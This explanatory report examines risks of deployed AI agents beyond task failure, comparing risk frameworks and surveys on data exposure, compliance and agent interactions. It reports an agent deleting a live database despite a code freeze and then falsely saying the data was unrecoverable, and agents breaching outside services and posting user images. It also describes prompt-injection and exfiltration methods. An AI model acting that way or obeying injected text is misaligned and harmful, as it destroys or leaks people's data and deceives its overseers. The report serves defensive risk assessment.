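# Risks of deployed AI agents beyond technical failure: data exposure, regulatory compliance and interactions between agents

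## What a deployed AI agent is and what testing it alone leaves out

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, use tools, observe the results and repeat until it has finished a task. A tool is a function that the model can call, for instance to search a database or send an email. Organisations use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Most testing checks whether an agent does this work well, but an agent that does can still cause harm by revealing a customer's data, by putting the organisation in breach of a legal duty, or through its interactions with other agents.

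### The loop and the parts around it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, the agent acts with the tools it has, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans again. An agent asked to refund a customer might look up the order, find that the customer paid in two instalments, revise its plan and issue two refunds. A chatbot that answers once, without acting and checking the result, is not an agent in this sense.

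The model only produces text. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns that text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and it can pause for a person's approval. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model tools and memory, which is information kept from one step or session to the next. A deployment adds credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems), the systems themselves, and sometimes other agents.

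These additions matter as much as the model does. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented incidents and found that what a person could see, stop or undo depended on the deployment's configuration as well as the model. The same model can therefore fail in different ways at two companies, even on the same task. The incidents come from public repositories, so the counts reflect what reached the press, not how often each failure occurs.

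An agent's provider builds or supplies it, its deployer puts it to use, and its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The first two are also legal terms. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both. Article 3 does not define the principal, who is often but not always the deployer. For example, when a customer sends a personal shopping agent to a retailer's website, the principal is the customer.

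### What a technical assessment measures

A technical failure occurs when an agent does its own task wrongly, for example by giving a false answer or taking a mistaken action. Assessors conventionally test for such failures by giving the agent tasks with known correct outcomes and counting how many it completes, how many false statements it makes and how often it takes an action it should not have.

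In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build applications by describing them in plain language, failed on all three counts. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with it. By SaaStr's account, the agent received empty results from some database queries and then ran destructive commands against the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had told it to change nothing (a code freeze) and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then stated falsely that the data was unrecoverable. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually.

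Repeated tests of the agent under a freeze might well have caught this, but part of the cause lay outside the agent. Replit's platform used a single database for both development and live data, so nothing separated experiments from real records. Wang and colleagues class the case as one of insufficient control because the user had set a constraint but had no way to enforce it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the same deletion when they argue that an average success rate hides much of what a deployer needs to know. It cannot separate an agent that fails on certain predictable tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. They propose twelve further measures. One of them, for consistency, takes the share *p* of repeated runs in which an agent completes a task and computes (2*p* − 1)². The score is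 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does).

They keep this score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high average. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

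One suggested test is whether the agent follows the rule that it should expose no personal data. A good technical assessment can therefore cover more than the task itself, provided somebody has written the right rule in advance, which is harder than it sounds.

### A correct result that still causes harm

In a hypothetical case, an appliance retailer deploys an agent to handle repairs, and a customer writes that her dishwasher leaks. The agent finds the order, identifies the worn seal and contacts a parts supplier's agent, which asks for "the customer's details". The retailer's agent sends the customer's file. The correct seal arrives at her address two days later, but the file also contained her payment history, two old complaints and a note that she is recovering from surgery and cannot lift anything.

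A technical assessor would pass this run because the agent chose the right part, stated nothing false, used only permitted tools and finished the job.

The exchange fails on data because the supplier needed a name, an address and a part number but received a medical note. This is data exposure, meaning that data reached a person, system or organisation that was not entitled to it, and it required no attacker. The exchange very probably fails on law too, because the retailer owes the customer duties over her personal data, which in many countries are stricter for health information, and nobody at the retailer decided that the supplier should have the note. The interaction between the agents also fails, although each did roughly what its owner had built it to do. One made a vague request and the other answered it in full. The supplier's agent may now keep the file in memory and forward it to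 a courier's agent, and the retailer can neither see nor undo this.

A rule against exposing personal data, applied literally, would block the delivery address needed to ship the seal. The rule has to specify who may receive which data and for what purpose, but an assessor who examines only the agent does not know who the recipients are.

Published tests would mostly miss the problem. *EEFA* (2026) points out that WebArena, a benchmark of realistic website tasks, does not measure how agents handle private information they encounter. Most public leaderboards still rank agents by a single outcome score, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and found technical measures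 in 83% of them and safety or governance measures in 53%.

That last figure is not negligible, and more specialised tests have appeared since. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 core benchmarks. Privacy, memory and interaction between agents are each the main subject of six to nine of them. But the interaction tests all run in sandboxes (closed test environments) with restricted tools, and the privacy tests measure privacy together with something else, such as tool misuse. The retailer's case runs through a customer database, an agent's tools and a message to another agent, but *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found no benchmark that follows an agent handling data through all of its channels, in one workflow and under a stated privacy policy.

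Many deployers do not use formal benchmarks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners with 86 deployed systems. They found that 75% of teams went without formal benchmarks and 74% of deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation. A person reviewing the dishwasher order would see a correct order for a seal and would find the exposure only by opening the attachment.

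### From risk factor to consequence

Reid and colleagues offer a causal model that covers both wrong actions and successful ones that cause harm. It traces how the conditions of a deployment lead to failures and then to harm, and places each control, or protective measure, at the point where it takes effect. The table applies their terms to the dishwasher case.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
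|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | A condition that makes failure likelier without being a failure itself | The agent can read whole customer files and exchanges free text with outside agents |
| Failure mode | A specific way in which the system can fail | Context leakage: the agent reveals to one party information it holds for another |
| Consequence | The harm that follows if nothing contains the failure | The supplier holds a medical note, and the retailer faces a complaint |
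| Prevention control | Acts between the risk factor and the failure | A form with fixed fields leaves room only for name, address and part number |
| Recovery control | Detects a failure under way and limits the harm | An alert on health information leads the retailer to request deletion |
| Foundational control | Supplies what other controls depend on | A log records which agent sent what to whom |
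| Assurance activity | Checks that the controls work | Testers plant fictitious customer files and search outgoing messages for them |

One risk factor can contribute to several failure modes, and one control can address several of them. An organisation can also have a risk factor without ever suffering the failure. Published frameworks categorise agent risks quite differently, but an assessor can trace any listed risk through the same chain.

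Replit's repairs after the deletion fit the model well. The company separated development databases from live ones, which is prevention, and improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, which is recovery. Its documentation now describes a separate production database for published applications. Replit also announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without changing anything, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

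Which controls are worthwhile depends on the risk. Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, essentially as the EU's AI Act defines it. The deployer has to estimate both for the particular deployment. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 20,000 repairs a year and sends too much information in one case out of 1,000. That makes about 20 exposures a year, yet a test of 200 cases would show none roughly four times out of five. Severity also varies widely, from a trivial leak of a part number to a serious leak of a medical note. Reid and colleagues therefore prescribe no fixed set of controls and leave the deployer to weigh the options, including not deploying.

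An organisational risk falls on one deployer, which can limit it with its own controls. The retailer, for example, can restrict what its agent is able to read and send. An ecosystem risk arises between organisations' systems, and no single deployer can control it. The retailer cannot control what the supplier's agent does with the file afterwards. Nor can it prevent a situation where many retailers' agents could respond to the same shortage at once and empty the supplier's stock. It can reduce its exposure to such events by, for example, keeping a second supplier.

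The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) says in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable. It adds that none of the failures is entirely new, but with agents they happen faster and on a larger scale, and people have fewer chances to catch them. How much a deployer can do also depends on the level of governance it shares with the other organisations involved.

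### How organisations deploy agents in 2026

For most organisations the ecosystem risks are still some way off. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and found two dominant patterns in mid-2026. The first is the internal productivity agent, such as a coding or research assistant, whose output a person or a program can check. The second is the customer-facing agent with a narrow job and strict limits, such as one that extracts information from submitted forms or answers queries from a handbook. Organisations rarely link different agents deliberately, and the researchers had not yet seen one do so across several business functions through explicit protocols.

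The earlier survey by Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Employees were the main users of 52% of deployed agents, customers of 40%, and other software of only 8%. In 68% of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened. The data date from April to November 2025 and over-represent the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages are rough.

Agents meet without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues note that productivity agents working for different people in one company can encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and code. Coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Consumers' own agents, which no company's risk department has approved, have begun to use customer-facing services.

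Meanwhile, a growing share of the tools downloaded for agents can take actions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. It divides them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

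These are shares of downloads, which are a proxy for use. A download shows that a tool was installed, not that an agent ever called it, and Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers that offer the tools. The data exclude private and in-house tools and may mostly show what developers are trying out. If each published tool is counted once, regardless of downloads, only 36% are action tools. The direction is still hard to dismiss, and it matters to the dishwasher case because an agent that can only read cannot send a file to a supplier. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Payments are a fast-growing exception. Stein counted 47 servers able to execute them in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

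## How published frameworks sort the risks of AI agents

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 classifications of AI risk. It is one of four recent classifications that deal directly with agents, along with guidance from six cyber security agencies, a list of ten risks from the security community OWASP, and a governance framework from the Singapore government. All four cover data exposure and interactions between agents, but they put them in very different parts of their classifications. Only the Eticas taxonomy has a category for breaches of law and internal rules.

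### Four ways of sorting the same risks

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper sorts risks into five classes. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, such as a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings. Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as a system that checks permissions once at start-up and never again. Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts unexpectedly or an attacker manipulates it. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to work out afterwards what caused an action.

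These classes mostly describe where a problem starts, so data exposure appears in several of them. The calendar bot is a privilege risk, eavesdropping on messages between agents is a structural risk, and a faulty tool that leaks data unnoticed is an accountability risk. The agencies say little about the law. In one scenario, fragmented logs make it hard to demonstrate compliance, and the agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability in their policies. Their general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

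In December 2025, OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance for software developers, released a list of what it considers the most critical security risks of agents, crediting more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), has ten entries: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

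Two of these concern interactions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry on communication (ASI07) as covering unauthenticated or unprotected messages, which let an attacker pose as an agent or insert instructions. It summarises the entry on cascading failures (ASI08) as covering errors in one agent that spread through connected workflows. ASI08 differs from the other entries because it describes how a fault spreads, whatever the fault was. Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide, gives poisoned memory as one possible starting point, so ASI08 overlaps with the list's separate entry on poisoned memory.

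Data exposure has no entry of its own in the OWASP list. TechRepublic's summary mentions leaked credentials under identity abuse and exposed data under supply chain vulnerabilities. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Risk Taxonomy*, another vendor's classification, maps "sensitive data exposure" to memory and context poisoning. This is a poor fit, since an agent can reveal a record that nobody has tampered with. Enkrypt AI also places untraceable reasoning, which it links to compliance risks, outside the OWASP list.

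Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reached version 1.5 in May and was updated again in June. It first sorts risks by outcome into five types: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. An agent that discloses data it failed to recognise as sensitive has caused a data breach, even if no attacker is involved. The framework treats sources of risk separately, and version 1.5 added risks from multiple agents, including miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which are also headings in the Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy.

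The five types do not include unlawful conduct. The closest is "unauthorised actions", but these are judged against an organisation's own instructions, policies and procedures. The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes of the first version. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* breaks version 1.5 into 18 risks and 94 controls. Some of the controls cover legal matters, such as data protection terms in supplier contracts.

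Eticas sells AI audits, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues designed its taxonomy for auditors. Version 3.0.0, from July 2026, has 10 categories and 70 subcategories. Privacy and Confidentiality covers data exposure. Governance includes failures to follow regulations, standards and internal policy. Agentic AI includes a group called multi-agent integrity, which covers coordination failures, conflicting objectives and cascades. Eticas publishes the 32 subcategories it considers established but keeps the other 38 and most of its test methods private, so a deployer can adopt the published headings but could not repeat most of the audits.

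| Framework | Data exposure | Compliance | Interactions between agents | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Several classes, chiefly privilege and structural risks | In passing, under accountability and governance | Structural risks, with some unstable interactions under behaviour | A class for breaches of legal duty |
| OWASP | Inside other entries, such as supply chain vulnerabilities | No entry | ASI07 (communication) and ASI08 (cascading failures) | Data exposure as a risk in its own right, and compliance |
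| IMDA | Its own type, data breaches | Not among the five types of risk | A separate part on systemic and multi-agent risks | A type for unlawful conduct |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Privacy and Confidentiality | Governance | Agentic AI, under multi-agent integrity | Copyright and patents, and public tests for most risks |

### How thinly older frameworks map onto agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also compared their eight public categories with 18 outside frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the OWASP list. For each category, they recorded whether a framework closely matched at least one subcategory, matched only weakly or did not match at all. Privacy and Confidentiality has a close match in 12 of the 18. Agentic AI has a close match in five, a weak match in two (the AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute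 NIST) and no match in the other 11. They attribute this to timing, because rules and standards take years to negotiate, while agents came into use within about 18 months.

The finding is plausible, but Eticas's own auditors judged the matches. The paper also states that every framework with direct coverage dates from 2025 or later, yet its table shows a close match with AIR 2024, a taxonomy that researchers compiled from government regulations and company policies. More importantly, a law can apply to agents even if its match is weak. The AI Act can bind a deployer without mentioning tool calls, and data protection duties fall under the privacy category, where the matches are strong.

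In the same table, the OWASP list and a profile for agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, match closely on agents and security but have no match under privacy or governance. ISO/IEC 42001 has close matches on privacy and governance but none on agents. Only three of the 18 documents match closely on agents, privacy and governance: AIR 2024, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. A deployer that works from a single document will therefore probably miss some risks.

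### One event under four frameworks

Data exposure is a harm, non-compliance is a breach of duty, and interaction between agents is a source of failure. Because these are different kinds of thing, a single incident can involve all three and need not be classified under only one. Similarly, a collision at a junction can cause an injury, involve a traffic offence and result from a bad road layout.

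Data exposure, regulatory breaches and harmful interactions between agents can also occur separately. An agent that emails its own company's secret recipe to a stranger exposes data, perhaps without breaking any law. An agent that fails to give a customer a legally required notice breaches a duty without exposing data. Two agents that both reorder the same stock have interacted badly without doing either. The categories still overlap somewhat, because the law often determines who is entitled to the data.

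Suppose that in the dishwasher case the supplier's agent also keeps the customer's file and forwards it to a courier's agent. The order is only a rubber seal, but the courier's agent reads that she cannot lift anything and books a two-person delivery at extra cost.

An assessor using the five risk classes of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would list the agent's access to whole customer files as a privilege risk. The assessor would list the note's transfer from supplier to courier as a structural risk, and the retailer's inability to trace that transfer as an accountability risk. None of the classes would prompt the assessor to check whether the retailer had broken the law.

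The OWASP list is harder to apply because there was no attack. Tool misuse fits best, since TechRepublic includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privilege among its causes, and a request for "the customer's details" is ambiguous. The courier's booking is a cascading failure. But if the agents had authenticated each other and encrypted their messages, the entry on insecure communication would not apply, even if the messages contained too much data.

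The disclosure fits Singapore's data breach type almost exactly, because the retailer's agent did not recognise the medical note as sensitive. The vague request is a case of miscoordination, and the booking is an erroneous action. Whether the disclosure also counts as unauthorised depends on whether the retailer had a policy on sharing health information. Without one, it would not count as unauthorised, but the retailer's legal position would very likely be worse.

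The event fits all three relevant categories of the Eticas taxonomy. It falls under privacy because the note reached the supplier, under governance because no process required anyone to decide what suppliers may receive, and under agentic AI because two agents misunderstood each other.

### Double counting and gaps

One objection to overlapping categories is that they distort an assessment by counting some incidents more than once. Suppose that in one year the retailer's agent causes 20 exposures like this one, five other breaches of law, and 15 other faults between agents, such as duplicate orders. These 40 incidents produce 80 entries (20 in the privacy register, 25 in the compliance register and 35 in the interaction register) because each exposure appears in all three. The benefits of controls are overstated in the same way. A form with fixed fields that prevents the 20 exposures appears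 to prevent 60 incidents.

This double counting comes from adding up the registers. The retailer can avoid it by keeping one record for each event, with as many labels as apply, and counting the records. It should also count the expense of contacting the customer once, even if both the privacy team and the lawyers list it. A fine is a separate cost and should be added to the total.

Gaps are the more serious part of the objection. When data is exposed without an attacker, the security team may treat it as a privacy matter, while the privacy team assumes that security checks all outgoing data. Overlap can make such gaps more likely, because each team has a reason to think another is handling the case.

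Giving every event a single class would not help much. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* does this for some harms involving tools, which it sorts by root cause rather than by what the agent visibly did. This is workable in a benchmark, where the designer usually knows the cause from having planted it. The dishwasher exposure had no single root cause, because the note would have stayed with the retailer if access had been narrower, the request had been clearer or there had been a rule about suppliers. Who hears about the event would then depend on which cause the assessor chose. If it is recorded as an access problem, an engineer narrows the permissions and the lawyers may never learn of it.

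Real incidents raise the same difficulty. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit deletion as an example of a rogue agent, while Wang and colleagues treat it as insufficient control. Under Singapore's types, it would be both a disruption to connected systems and, because a code freeze was in place, an unauthorised action. Calling it a rogue agent suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model, while calling it insufficient control suggests a freeze that the user can enforce. Separating the databases, as Replit later did, would have limited the damage whichever label was right.

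Defenders of overlapping categories can reply that these categories bring the right people into the assessment. A privacy specialist would ask whether the supplier needed the medical note. A lawyer would ask whether the retailer was allowed to share it and whom it must now inform. A system architect would ask why the agent could send free text to an outside agent. Each question leads to a different control, and a team with only one of these people would probably stop after finding one.

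This reply is persuasive about finding problems. It does not help with the counting, which still needs the single record, and it is less convincing for a small firm where one person does all three jobs and uses the categories as a checklist. It is also a claim about how organisations divide up work, and a trial could prove it wrong.

### What a sound classification would need

The single record should have separate fields for the cause, the failure mode, the harm and the duty breached. Some existing schemes partly do this. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are novel or already known from other AI systems. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, define vulnerability, threat and harm separately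 and pair failures with the harms they cause. For instance, privilege escalation leads to an agent reading or changing protected data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate a risk from the mechanisms through which it appears, much as medicine separates a disease from its symptoms.

The separation also matters for scoring severity. In the Eticas method, a model that repeats personal data from its training gets the worst severity score once it does so in 30% of trials. The threshold is 60% for personal data that a user has entered, because the user at least knows that the model has the data. The harm is the same in both cases, so a register that recorded only the harm would not show which threshold applies.

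Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate the method with published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three. An average (here 45%) would hide this spread, so the researchers grade by the worst result and note how widespread the problem is. The tests used an old model without tools, so they illustrate the grading but don't show how current agents behave.

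A sound classification also needs to include risks its makers have no test for yet, as the Eticas taxonomy does with leakage from one customer's data to another's. An organisation can find risks missing from its list by comparing it with another organisation's complete list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with NIST's twelve risks of generative AI and found that it covered seven directly and four partly but missed intellectual property. A deployer could make the same comparison with the ten OWASP entries in an afternoon.

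Finally, each field needs a named owner, and the record should state which parts of the risk the deployer's own controls can reach.

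## Data exposed through an agent's access and credentials

The retailer's agent could send a medical note to a supplier only because it could open whole customer files. Many exposures start with an agent that has more access than its task needs. The agent inherits the rights of a person or an account, reads too much, sends what it has read to an outside company, and keeps its credentials after the task ends. All of this also makes attacks easier.

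### How access becomes exposure

An agent needs an account to access other systems. The quickest option is to run it under the account of the employee who starts it, or under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The agent then has all of that account's permissions. Docker, which makes software for isolating applications, describes malware that exploited this. The malware looked for a coding agent already installed on a developer's computer, which could read anything the developer could, and used it to list the credentials there rather than searching for them directly.

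Excess access rights matter more for an agent than for an employee, who may never use most of them. According to Endor Labs, a security vendor, coding assistants read a whole project to understand it, including .env files, which store settings and often real passwords. Developers can exclude these files from published code, but an assistant can still read a password and copy it into a new file, which the developer then publishes.

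When an agent reads a file, the contents often go to another company, because many organisations use models that run on the provider's servers and the harness has to send the model whatever the agent has read. The contract may well allow the provider to receive a customer's source code, but hardly any customer intends it to have the passwords to live systems.

Those passwords often keep working for years. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, rechecked credentials it had found exposed in 2022, and 64% were still valid in early 2026 (Security Ledger, 2026). Other people's agents can also use them. OpenAI found its own models using publicly exposed credentials during training and evaluation, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*.

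TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a 2026 case in which a coding assistant exposed passwords during an ordinary task. A quality assurance engineer had asked it to examine some proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token for GitLab, the service that held the code. The token was in a configuration file along with production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an external AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share) and exposed more passwords. In one session it wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

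The only source for this is NordLayer, a security vendor that observed the sessions with its own monitoring product. TechRadar names neither the company nor the AI service, and it mentions no misuse of the passwords. The harm depends on how long the service kept the text and who could read it. The sequence is still believable, because every step follows from an ordinary instruction and the one token the assistant needed was stored with other credentials.

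### Permissions that are safe alone and unsafe together

Suppose the retailer deploys a second agent to answer complaints by email. It can read customer records, read incoming email and send replies. A manager who reviewed these permissions one at a time would probably approve all three, since the job needs them.

Then an email arrives that complains about a kettle and also contains an instruction to forward the last 50 customer records to an outside address. The model receives both the retailer's instructions and the email as text, and it cannot reliably tell which to obey. If the agent forwards the records, this is a prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads is followed as if it were an instruction. Removing any one of the three permissions prevents the leak.

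| Permission removed | What the email can still achieve | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading customer records | Unwanted messages from the retailer's address | The agent cannot look up the kettle |
| Reading outside text | Nothing, because the agent never sees it | The agent cannot read complaints |
| Sending messages | A misleading draft, which an employee may catch | An employee has to send every reply |

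Reviewing combinations of permissions is much more work than reviewing each permission separately. An agent with ten permissions has 120 possible sets of three, and most of them are harmless. It is more practical to ask whether the agent can reach private data, whether strangers can supply text that it reads, and whether it can send information out.

An agent can send private data to outsiders even without an email tool. Willison's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes an early example from 2023. An injected instruction could make ChatGPT display an image from any website, with private data encoded in the image's web address. Loading the image sent the data to whoever ran the website. OpenAI responded by having the interface check whether an image was safe before loading it.

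OpenAI has since adopted a broader rule for agents, summarised by the marketing company Stan Ventures. An agent may automatically load only web addresses that OpenAI has already seen on the public internet. An address with a customer's record newly encoded in it would fail this test. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere and partly because people learn to ignore frequent warnings.

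Web requests can also leak data by accident. Fortune (2026) reports that agents from a swarm linked to OpenAI requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. The requests put the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

A person's permissions can also combine with an agent's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that a user with few permissions manipulates into doing something the user could not do directly. At the retailer, a warehouse temp with no access to customer records might ask the complaints agent for a neighbour's purchase history. The system should check the permissions of both the agent and the person asking. If it checks only the agent's, the log will show permitted activity by a trusted account.

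### Two exposures with disputed details

An agent can expose data that it cannot access. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says that the agent responded without permission. An employee acted on its flawed advice, which opened large amounts of data to engineers who had no authority to see it for more than two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

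ITPro describes the exposed data as sensitive user data. Meta confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". Both could be true if the engineers could open the data but none of them did anything improper with it. It is unclear from these statements whether anyone looked at the data.

Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. That seems right, and it limits what access controls on agents can achieve. The employee was allowed to make the change, so narrower permissions for the agent would not have blocked it. Requiring a second person to approve any change to who can see user data might have blocked it.

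In OpenAI's case, agents exposed data without an employee acting on their advice. On 25 September 2026, the company disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that most of this data did not come from users, but that OpenAI had found 53 instances in which agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, which makes an image hard to find, but anyone with the link can still open it.

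People had uploaded the leaked images to ChatGPT from accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI removes account details from such material and then runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. The agents posted the images before OpenAI introduced the safeguards it added after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes that break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. By late September, the hosting sites had removed most but not all of the images.

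OpenAI called the posting an inappropriate use of the data, but it is less clear how private the images were. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that the company declined to say whether they showed real people or when the agents posted them. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details. A photograph of a passport, for example, can identify someone without an account name. The number is provisional because OpenAI is reviewing its logs backwards, month by month.

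PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not notify the people affected, because its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from linking the images back to them. Anonymisation made the images less revealing, but it also left their owners unable to ask for the images to be removed.

Business customers were probably not affected. OpenAI excludes their data from training unless an administrator opts in (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). But Conrad Stosz, a researcher at the AI oversight nonprofit Transluce, told Mills that a company's own agent could plausibly reveal sensitive information in much the same way. It would need only an instruction, access to the information and an action that disclosed some of it.

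### How often agents expose data

Most of the figures in circulation come from three 2026 reports, each sponsored by a company that sells security products. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed organisations with Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities, and Infosecurity Magazine covered the results in April. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff that 1Password, which sells password management, ran in late May and early June. The newsletter AI Central quotes figures from the 2026 edition of IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches. All three outlets paraphrase the survey questions instead of quoting them word for word, so the table uses their paraphrases.

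| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Question, as paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, April 2026 | Token Security | Organisations; number not given by Infosecurity Magazine | Did AI agents cause at least one cybersecurity incident in the past 12 months? | 65% |
| 1Password, July 2026 | 1Password | 1,000 staff at large US firms; this question covers developers who use agents | Has the company had a breach or security incident tied to overprivileged non-human identities? | 33% |
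| IBM, 2026 | IBM | Organisations with an AI-related breach; number not given by AI Central | Did the organisation lack proper access controls? | 92% |

The 65% and the 33% measure different things. 1Password's 33% covers incidents involving "non-human identities", which include the accounts of ordinary software, so some of those incidents may not have involved an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's 65% covers any incident that agents caused, whatever the harm. Data was exposed in 61% of cases. If that is a share of the organisations with an incident, about 40% of all respondents had an exposure (0.65 × 0.61).

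The share of companies that had an incident is also of little use for estimating the risk of any one agent. A company that runs 100 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of an incident in a year, has a 63% chance of at least one. A company with a single, much more dangerous agent could have the same chance. A deployer would be misreading the survey if it entered 65% in its risk register as the likelihood of an incident with its new complaints agent.

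IBM's 92% figure covers only organisations that had already suffered an AI-related breach. It means little without the share of other organisations that lacked the same controls. If that share were also about 90%, missing controls would barely distinguish the two groups. The report's governance figures also cover breached organisations, and the share of these without an AI governance policy rose from 63% to 68% in a year.

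Sponsors have a reason to choose broad definitions and publicise the largest numbers, although sponsorship does not make the survey answers false. People who already worry about agents may also be more willing to respond. Answers about a respondent's own practice are more useful than answers about "incidents", because they leave less to interpretation. In 1Password's survey, 71% of respondents said that their agents could reach sensitive information, and 40% of developers gave agents access that persisted after the task. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data that nobody had approved them to access. In an older survey by SailPoint, another vendor of access management, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems, according to ITPro.

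In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see the agents on their networks, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. At least half must therefore have reported both. Some may have become confident because they had just found those agents, but the overlap suggests that confidence alone is weak evidence that an organization can see all its agents.

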